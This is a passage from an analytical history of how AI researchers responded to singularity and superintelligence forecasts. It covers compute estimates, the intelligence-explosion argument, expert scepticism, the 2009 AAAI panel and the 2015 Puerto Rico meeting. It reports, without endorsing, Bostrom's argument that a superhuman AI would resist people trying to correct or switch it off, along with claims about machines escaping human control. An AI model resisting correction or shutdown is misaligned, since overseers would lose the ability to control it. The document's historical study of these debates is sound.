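AI researchers also spoke at futurist events such as the Singularity Summit, whose speakers included Rodney Brooks, who later told reporters that AI was not at a sudden inflection point, and Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars at Stanford. Wang, an AGI researcher, thinks human-level AI had become "less taboo (though still far from popular)" by 2004 to 2007.

Researchers could apparently discuss human-level AI in a mainstream venue if they treated it as a distant research problem and started with rat-level intelligence. People got into trouble when they gave a date or described what would happen afterwards. Their colleagues seem to have objected to the claims and not to the people making them, but their reactions can't show which mattered more, because nearly all the people who kept to modest claims were established academics and those who made bold ones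 mostly were not. Minsky is the obvious exception, an established academic who made bold claims without getting into trouble.

### Drexler and the chemists

Nanotechnology is a comparable case involving several of the same people. K. Eric Drexler popularised the word in *Engines of Creation* (1986), for which Minsky wrote the foreword. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might consume the living world. Joy's essay spread that fear to a much larger audience just as the US government was launching a big nanotechnology programme.

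Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, but there wouldn't be room for them because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that his designs used no such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with molecular machines. The two men debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley told Drexler that he and his circle "have scared our children," though he also admitted that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his own interest in nanotechnology.

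That same week President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Drexler's supporters had hoped it would require a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was feasible. The final text instead required a study of "molecular self-assembly", which is closer to what chemists already did. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an Emerging Technology*, analyse the dispute as a case of scientists and their allies setting the limits of a new field. The dispute closely fits Gieryn's idea of expulsion, since chemists ended up in control of a field that Drexler had named.

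The case of AI is only partly similar. In both fields, a populariser attached vast hopes and fears to a technical subject, and researchers found him embarrassing. But the chemists had a very large public programme to protect when they disowned Drexler. AI researchers had nothing comparable at stake in the same period, and there is no record of them lobbying to keep Kurzweil or Yudkowsky out of anything. The claims about superhuman machines had also come from AI's own founders, so the field could hardly treat them as an outside idea. Drexler also had an argument to answer, because Smalley publicly explained why he thought assemblers couldn't work, whereas Legg met only eye-rolling at conferences.

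## Why researchers found the futurists' arguments weak, and the replies

Some researchers engaged with the futurists' arguments. Drew McDermott, who had introduced the 1984 panel on the "AI Winter", wrote a critique of Kurzweil, and in 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Goertzel's reaction to it. Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of AI researchers, in universities and companies, remained deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. Fisher and Severini cite this as a sign of academic bias, but it may equally be because researchers had looked at the arguments and found them poor.

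Researchers who gave reasons mostly doubted that a computer as powerful as a brain would soon think like one, that a machine able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion, or that a machine that can do something impressive must be close to doing everything.

### How much computing a brain does

Moravec wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. To predict a date from that premise, he had to estimate how much computing a brain does.

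In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He chose the retina because scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and because he and others had written robot vision programs that do similar work. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

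Moravec admitted that this was probably too little to simulate every neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of a thousand or so neurons. As a check, he pointed out that Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and played about as well as Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he gave no independent reason for that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth sounds just as plausible, so the check does little to support his figure.

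In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a machine that does the same job as all the brain's regions, and about 10¹⁹ for one that simulates the important details of every neuron.

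These estimates differ by a factor of up to 100,000, which looks fatal to any forecast that depends on them. It does surprisingly little damage, because computing power was growing by repeated doubling. The calculation is:

years to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Moravec wrote that a typical AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. When he wrote *Rise of the Robots*, a laptop offered slightly more than that for $1,600, not far from the $1,000 at which he thought a machine "brain" would make economic sense. His target of 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times the 1998 figure, or 17.6 doublings away. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Multiplying 17.6 by each doubling time gives the middle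 column below. The columns on either side use brain estimates a hundred times smaller and larger, both of which have also appeared in print.

| Doubling time | 10¹² a second (Moravec's 1974 estimate) | 10¹⁴ a second (Moravec's 1998 estimate) | 10¹⁶ a second (Kurzweil's 2005 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2009 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2014 | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2020 | 2033 | 2047 |

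A hundredfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by about 7 years at the fastest doubling rate and 13 at the slowest. Kurzweil put the effect of a factor of 100 at about six years. Delaying the date by a century at the 18-month rate would require Moravec's figure to be too low by a factor of about 10²⁰. A critic who said that nobody knows how much computing a brain does was therefore right, but that uncertainty has little effect on the forecast date. The doubling time was a better assumption to challenge, since changing it from 12 months to 24 moves the middle date by 17 years.

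Moravec's own dates moved for another reason. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls estimating in 1974 that an Apollo-scale effort could wire together a million of Intel's new chips and reach 10¹² operations a second in about ten years. No such effort appeared, and by the mid-1980s he was waiting for ordinary computers to get cheap enough. He then predicted 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised the target to 10¹⁴ and lowered the price to $1,000, with the date still at about 2030.

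Moravec did well on hardware alone. In late 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that does about 83 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion he predicted and within the decade he gave. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2023, more than a hundred times what that card can do by the same measure, though simpler, less precise arithmetic narrows the gap. Much of his error came from the growth rate he assumed. His published formula implies a doubling every 14 months in 2000 and every 11 months by 2023, but chip progress did not keep accelerating that way. He had also assumed that, from 2000 on, computers would do a less demanding kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which he counted as a gain of at least a factor of 100.

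### The missing software

A fast computer is useless without the right programs, and AI's founders made this objection before any futurist appeared. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which Brooks quotes, described "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have" as a bigger obstacle than a lack of machine capacity. Moravec remembers McCarthy, his adviser, arguing that existing computers were powerful enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

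When Moravec first estimated that matching a brain would take 10¹² operations a second, AI researchers had machines that did a million. His colleagues called the estimate "horribly pessimistic" because it meant their machines were too slow by a factor of a million. By 1998 many long-time AI researchers were scoffing at him for optimism and suggesting it would take a few centuries instead. Moravec had raised his estimate but otherwise hardly changed his argument, while his colleagues had come to think they had further to go.

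Moravec also had a reply to people who cited the field's failures. He wrote that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the ones running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. At first researchers used the largest machines available. Later they had less money to share among more groups, so they bought cheaper computers of roughly the same speed. He put 1 MIPS at barely the mental power of an insect. If he was right, thirty years of disappointment showed only that computers that weak can't produce human intelligence. This argument was convenient for him, but he had some evidence for it, because speech recognition, reading of printed text and self-driving vehicles all improved once researchers got faster machines in the 1990s.

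Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known argument about software in MIT Technology Review in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, science would have to accelerate massively, because researchers have barely started.

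Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last. They also doubted that a good enough scan could replace understanding. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how it flies. Brooks later gave an example that fits their argument better. Biologists have mapped every connection among the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but still can't simulate how they produce much of its behaviour.

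Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying, and had cited only the 2001 essay. The complaint was fair, since even that essay calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In Edge's *The Singularity*, a published talk, Kurzweil had said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was "more controversial". For the software, he expected engineers to copy the brain's design, at first from thin slices of frozen brain and by about 2030 with robots the size of blood cells travelling through the capillaries. But that is a separate forecast, and smooth graphs of computer prices are not evidence for it.

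Kurzweil also argued that software had improved, citing a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain can't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome, which specifies it, compresses to about 50 million bytes. Neither point fully answers the objection. Researchers already knew how to state and solve the planning problem, but nobody knew how to state the problem of general intelligence. And a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, as the worm shows.

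Kurzweil's argument for 2045 also rests almost entirely on amounts of computing power. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it, the computing power produced each year will equal that of all living human brains in the early 2030s, and a billion times that by the mid-2040s. Even if every figure is right, the argument leaves open what software the computers will run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read Kurzweil's book and, in *The Singularity Is Far*, granted that people might have superintelligent AI within a century, but thought it "not quite so likely as commonly supposed".

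Later progress doesn't fit either side's argument very well. Researchers trained fairly simple neural networks on more and more data, with more and more computing power, rather than deriving their software from brain scans or a science of the brain. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same proportion, so progress is predictable but each further gain requires a larger increase in computing power.

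Moravec came close to describing this in 1998. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, to learn from large collections of examples and pass the results to many smaller machines. Allen and Greaves had listed building something from scratch as one way to get the software, but did not expect it to succeed by 2045, which is still nineteen years away. Scaling has shown that more computing power can produce much of the ability that critics thought would need new ideas. But the dates in the table rest on the assumption that a machine becomes as intelligent as a person when its computing power matches a brain's, and scaling has not shown that this is true.

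### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's 1965 argument is only a few sentences long. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

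Good's definition supports nearly every step of his argument except the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in 2010. He reasoned that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, that it will lead within decades to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead within further decades to superintelligence. He allowed for what he called defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision by people or machines not to go ahead. He also stated the assumption Good had left out, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The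 article drew 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity*.

A simple equation shows why that assumption matters:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here I is the intelligence of the best machines, measured somehow, and the left-hand side is how fast it rises. The constant c sets the overall speed, and the exponent k measures how much better machines get at improving machines as their intelligence grows. Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage rate of growth, cI^(k−1). The outcome depends on whether k is below, equal to or above 1.

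If k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as I rises, so the machines keep getting better but each doubling takes longer. If k is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, each gain speeds up the next so much that I becomes infinite at a definite date. No physical quantity can do that, so in practice the equation would stop applying once the machines ran short of energy, chips or something else. The table starts all three cases at I = 1 with growth of 10% a year.

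| Years from start | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | Infinite at year 10 |

After five years, an observer with slightly imprecise measurements could not tell the slowing case from the exponential one, and might well miss the case that would reach infinity in another five years.

Kurzweil's 2005 appendix contains the same equation, with knowledge in place of intelligence. He noted that any exponent above 1 produces a true mathematical singularity, but he declined to predict one, although he is the person most closely associated with the word "singularity". He found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a universe with finite matter and energy, and he thought the data fitted a slower formula in which growth keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite.

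His simplest model has k equal to 1 because he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions guarantee exponential growth. The second is doubtful, since it implies that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge late in the process as early on. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found ideas getting harder to find in fields from computer chips to farming. Research productivity may be halving about every 13 years.

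That finding is evidence against an explosion, but weaker evidence than it seems. Human researchers take decades to raise and train. If machines did the research, people could add researchers by building more computers, and enough extra researchers could make up for the falling productivity of each one. Nobody could say in advance whether they would.

François Chollet, a machine learning researcher then at Google, expected diminishing returns to outweigh the gains from self-improvement. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that a mind's achievements depend heavily on its surroundings, and that most human intelligence lies in books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. He also argued that civilisation already improves itself, since science produces tools that help scientists, without causing an intelligence explosion. Science has used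 exponentially more people and money to make roughly steady progress. When researchers speed up one part of a system, he said, another part becomes the bottleneck.

This objection was better than most because Chollet gave examples of self-improving systems that people can observe. But all of those systems include people working at human speed. An intelligence explosion is supposed to begin when machines replace those people, so the examples can't show what would happen then.

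Most of Chollet's colleagues agreed with him. A panel of the main American AI society had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009, and Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that most AI researchers still discounted the idea. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) describe a related objection that present systems seem unlikely to improve themselves, because they are fairly simple mathematical objects that improve mainly when people add data. They reply that some new discovery could produce a self-improving system at once. That is true, and it is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't establish how likely such a discovery is.

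None of these people had measured k. By 2026 researchers could at least look for the feedback Good described, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. That September, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This supports Chollet's side for now, but we can't infer from it whether the loops will stay weak. They could strengthen as machines take over the parts of research that people still do, and the early years look most alike in the table above.

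### From a good demonstration to a general mind

Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) explains how people misread demonstrations. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that she also knows what a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw it and whether it is good to eat. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 had none of this knowledge. Brooks argued that people see a machine perform one task and credit it with the competence a person would need to do it. Dreyfus made a similar argument about the first-step fallacy, but Brooks made his as an established AI researcher.

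Another of Brooks's seven sins was assuming that exponential growth will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year from 2002 to 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers had no use for more. Brooks also complained about forecasters who imagine a technology so far beyond the present one that nobody knows its limits, which makes claims about it impossible to refute. The Edinburgh anatomists had made the same complaint about phrenology.

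Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People treat progress on a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines. They describe programs with words such as "understand" and are then misled by those words, as McDermott had warned in 1976. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, when it may depend on having a body and living among other people.

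The futurists already knew some of this. Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that calculation is easy for machines and walking is hard, which is now often called Moravec's paradox. In 1998 he compared computers to water rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the valleys, chess on the foothills and social interaction on the peaks. The water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within half a century. Unlike the inference Mitchell criticises, this doesn't treat victory at chess as a sign that everything else will soon follow. But it does assume that computers will keep gaining abilities and that computing power drives those gains.

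Moravec also replied that the experts were the ones who misperceived machines. Deep Blue's builders saw only a large database and raw speed in it, while Kasparov thought he was facing an "alien intelligence". Moravec expected the engineers who know a robot's mechanism best to be the last to admit that it has a mind, because examining the mechanism doesn't reveal a mind, just as examining a brain through a microscope doesn't. He may be right about engineers, but if an expert's doubt counts only as a symptom of knowing too much, no expert can offer evidence against him.

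Researchers have recently had much the same argument about language models. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read a place's approximate latitude and longitude from a model's internal activity when it processed the place's name, and some people concluded that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried a similar method on a small, untrained network. They gave it data about places in ten countries, including blurred coordinates, along with many random numbers. A simple formula still recovered a recognisable map from the network's activity. They concluded that meaningful patterns inside a model are no evidence of AGI.

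Their experiment is a good warning about a popular inference, but it is a weak comparison because they put the coordinates into the network themselves, so recovering them isn't surprising. Gurnee and Tegmark's model received only names and had to learn the locations from its training text. That is still a long way from general intelligence, but the untrained network couldn't do that.

### Whether experts can feel the distance

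Brooks and Mitchell showed that a forecaster can't conclude from an impressive result that AGI is near. Many researchers went further and said that it was far away. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed that claim in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that researchers judge how far away a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with the tools they have, and that it feels hard until shortly before somebody succeeds. He cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. He also cited Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and ran the first reactor in 1942.

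As a small test, he had also asked a panel of AI experts at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one proposed a high score on a benchmark that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, other researchers had made unexpectedly large progress on it, though they had not reached the score the expert named.

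Wright and Fermi are memorable because their mistakes suit Yudkowsky's argument. Both thought a breakthrough was further off than it was. Simon and Minsky were just as expert and made the opposite mistake. The four cases suggest that experts are bad at judging how far off a breakthrough is, and Armstrong and Sotala found the same in the forecasts they collected. This weakens the case of the researchers who said "centuries", but it doesn't support anyone who said "decades".

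Brooks did at least make predictions that can be checked. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he scores every New Year's Day and plans to keep scoring until 2050. For each event he gives a year before which it won't happen, a year by which it will, or "not in my lifetime". He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted this as fulfilled by ChatGPT and similar systems, which is generous, since they are themselves a product of deep learning. He also admitted that a year earlier he had been expecting something different. He predicts that no robot will be as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His Frisbee example is already out of date, because chatbots can now answer all the questions about Frisbees that he listed.

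In his 2018 essay on the origins of AI, Brooks judged the people as well as the arguments. He looked up the output of an unnamed institute in the San Francisco Bay Area that works on the mathematics of making AGI safe, a description that fits Yudkowsky's. It had produced 93 papers, talks and reports since 2001, about what he would expect from one middling professor with students. By his count, 36 of them merely predicted when AGI would arrive, as did all ten of its journal articles. He added that two research groups he had belonged to, on artificial life and on simulated animal behaviour, had also failed at their original goals.

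Brooks's figures on publications were a good answer to journalists who thought that such groups were about to build AGI. But they don't refute Yudkowsky, because they have no bearing on whether Good's argument is sound or whether the institute was right to worry.

### What history can settle

Fisher and Severini trace such disputes to assumptions more than to technical knowledge. They name three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who don't: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovations will keep outpacing the obstacles to them.

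Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* but rejects the conclusions Kurzweil drew from it. Modis holds that anything growing under competition eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, and that Kurzweil mistakes the steep middle of the curve for endless acceleration. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He says he and Modis differ only about how long the levelling takes. The data fit both views while a curve is still steep.

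Past forecasts give both men reason for caution. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

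They are right that no experiment can show what technology will do over a century, but they understate what evidence can show. Whether more computing power makes a model more capable was an open question in 1998, and researchers have since largely answered it by measurement. Economists can now also try to measure whether progress in AI research speeds up further progress. The software objection was therefore sound when Allen and Greaves made it, because nobody could then show that computing power would produce the missing abilities, but it is much weaker now. The objection that nobody knew k was sound in 1965 and still is.

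Researchers' arguments were much weaker when they predicted how long it would take themselves. Moravec had a rough estimate, a growth rate and a calculation that anyone could check and correct. The colleagues who told him it would take "a few centuries" had, as far as he reports, no calculation. Doubts about the evidence justified refusing to believe his date, but not adopting a later one, and they hardly explain why so few people thought the question worth even a brief argument.

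## Public disputes over who counts as an expert, 2009 to 2017

### The panel at Asilomar

The main American AI society, by then called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave the futurists their first official answer. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He asked the members to consider whether machines might reach or surpass human abilities, and to respond to fears that people could lose control of them. In the panel's charge, which AAAI still publishes, the organisers cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, and in the next sentence mention films about machines that escape control.

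The panel had 25 members, counting the chairs, and nearly all were established AI researchers. They included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and David Waltz, who was one of the few researchers in the 1980s to predict a date for human-level AI. Kurzweil, Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel were not on it. The chairs don't mention asking the society's ordinary members for their views. A later panel of 24 researchers did so in a survey that drew 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025).

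The members talked by email and phone for several months in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress and the loss of control. Milind Tambe's group dealt with disruptive advances, and Waltz's with ethics and law. On 21 and 22 February 2009, 19 of the 25 members met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

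In their interim report of August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman describe the panel as sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They attribute the "radical views" to "futurists and science-fiction authors", give Kurzweil as their example of a utopian, and trace fears of catastrophe to popular novels and films. They mention neither Good's 1970 explanation of how an ultraintelligent machine might resist its operators nor the years of work on the danger by Yudkowsky's institute.

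The members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but Horvitz and Selman don't say which writing or what the members thought was wrong with it. The closest they come to giving a reason is a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress is a decent reason to expect human-level machines to arrive late, but it has no bearing on what such machines could do once built.

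The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists". Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and separate its possible forms. The chairs expected this research to clarify how likely each form was. These suggestions fit together badly, because although people can reasonably doubt a vague idea, a campaign to reassure the public about it ought to wait until the idea has been defined. Judging by the press coverage in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, the reassurance didn't reach the public anyway. The *New York Times* ran its story in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

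At least one panel member, McAllester, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves, and he called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". The blogger Scott Alexander collected his statements in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, along with an account of a conversation in which McAllester said the singularity might come within a couple of decades. McAllester chaired the subgroup on control, so the panel had put a believer in Good's argument in charge of examining it, but the interim report described the panel only as sceptical "overall". Horvitz (2016), a set of slides titled *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the same discussions had found "differences" over superintelligence. Both summaries may be accurate, since most members could have been sceptical while a few were not. The chairs published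 no count, and AAAI's page on the panel has no final report.

### What changed Selman's mind

In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman looks back at the panel from about five years later. He recalls a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. He writes that warnings about risk had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He mentions their source and their tone together, so it is hard to tell which had put his colleagues off.

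By the time Selman made the slides, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, and he gives only technical and financial reasons for the change. The main one is that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on programs that reason and plan, assuming that something else would supply the programs with a description of their surroundings, but nothing did. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove more or less blind. Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect them to the earlier programs. Selman also mentions the large sums that Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending.

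Selman, a co-chair of the sceptical panel, thought the success of neural networks supported Moravec's view that AI had mostly been waiting for faster computers. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that the field had not seen this coming and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Moravec, one of the singularity writers, had therefore been right about something important that most specialists had missed.

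Selman's slides are good evidence that researchers responded to results, but weaker evidence of how many did, because "a good fraction" is vague. He also acknowledged unsolved problems. One of his examples, taken from the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, is a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" refers to the table, but Selman doubted that machines had the common sense to work this out.

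### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller. Its central argument is that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goal its builders gave it, and that they could easily specify that goal badly. Even if the machine didn't hate anyone, it would resist people who tried to correct it, because it couldn't achieve its original goal if they switched it off or reprogrammed it. Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to solve the problem before anyone built such a machine.

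Famous people outside AI also warned about superhuman machines. In August 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, tweeting that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was worried too.

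Critics could easily answer that none of them built AI systems. Alexander quotes a writer in *Popular Science* who assured readers that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, and another article that asked what "actual" AI researchers thought and then quoted only sceptics. But when Hawking published an article on the danger in May 2014, his three co-authors included an AI researcher, Stuart Russell, whose textbook most AI students used. People generally remember it as Hawking's article. His name probably brought it far more readers but also made it easier for researchers to dismiss.

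Ng, by then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, replied in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that trying to stop AI from turning evil would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it now. The interviewer described Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" and contrasted them with Ng, who built AI for a living. The interviewer also noted that Demis Hassabis, who built AI for a living too, had made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

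Ng also had a technical argument. Translation programs had processed practically every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was right that machines learned inefficiently, but more data and computing power have since made up for much of that.

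The comparison with Mars works only if the danger is very distant and nobody can usefully prepare for it. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng did not answer directly. He later said that it might take hundreds or thousands of years for an AI to turn evil, but added "I don't know", so the distance was a guess. He had a better case that nobody could usefully prepare. In early 2015, a machine learning laboratory that wanted to study the problem would have had trouble finding an experiment to run, although "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed several the next year.

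Ng also made the worry easier to dismiss by talking about software turning "evil" and machines becoming conscious, neither of which Bostrom's argument requires. He kept using the comparison for at least two years. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he applied it to "killer robots" at a conference. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted another version, along with his complaint that the hype about evil AI distracted people from the jobs that ordinary AI would destroy. That complaint deserved a hearing regardless of one's views on superintelligence, because politicians who worry about one problem have less time for the other.

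### Puerto Rico

A month before Ng's interview, some people from each side had met in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, invited AI researchers and people from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes to a meeting there from 2 to 5 January 2015. It did not invite journalists. Richard Sutton told the meeting that there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of those present, and that such machines would not be under human control.

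Soon afterwards the institute published an open letter that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Hawking and Musk signed it, and so did Russell, Horvitz, the three founders of DeepMind and, later, thousands of others.

The letter gave no date for human-level AI and did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. The accompanying list of research topics ranged from the law on self-driving cars to the control of superintelligent machines, so even researchers who thought the singularity was nonsense could sign. Their signatures are not evidence of support for the futurists' forecasts. Researchers seem to have found a question about engineering much easier to endorse than a prediction. Still, the 2009 panel had discussed the futurists in their absence, and six years later its co-chair signed a letter from an institute that shared many of their worries.

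Russell reported that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were telling him privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. If so, public statements understated how worried researchers were. But he had become a sort of ambassador for the cause, so worried colleagues were probably more likely to confide in him than uninterested ones.

### Alexander's list

Alexander wrote his post because he thought critics kept changing their standard for whose opinion counted. Around 2007, he recalled, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. When Gates, Hawking and Musk came to believe in it, people objected that none of them was a real expert.

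So he listed real experts, including only professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or well-respected scientists in industry. Each had to have made strong statements about an approaching singularity or about extreme risk from superintelligence. Ten living researchers met the standard, among them Russell, McAllester, Sutton, Legg, Moravec and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory built some of the most advanced neural networks of the time, and he added Turing and Good to the list.

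Ten names are enough to refute the claim that no expert was worried, but not to show how common the worry was, because Alexander looked for believers, just as the journalists he criticised had looked for sceptics. The people on his list also held different views. Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humanity, which makes him an odd choice for a list of researchers raising the alarm.

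The list includes Andrew Davison, a professor who worked on robot vision at Imperial College London. He wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, partly because of progress in his subject. He found Kurzweil's book "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling", but admitted that saying so might be risky among "the proper scientific circles to which I hope I belong(!)". The exclamation mark suggests that he was half joking, but he would have had no reason to joke about the risk if he had felt quite safe.

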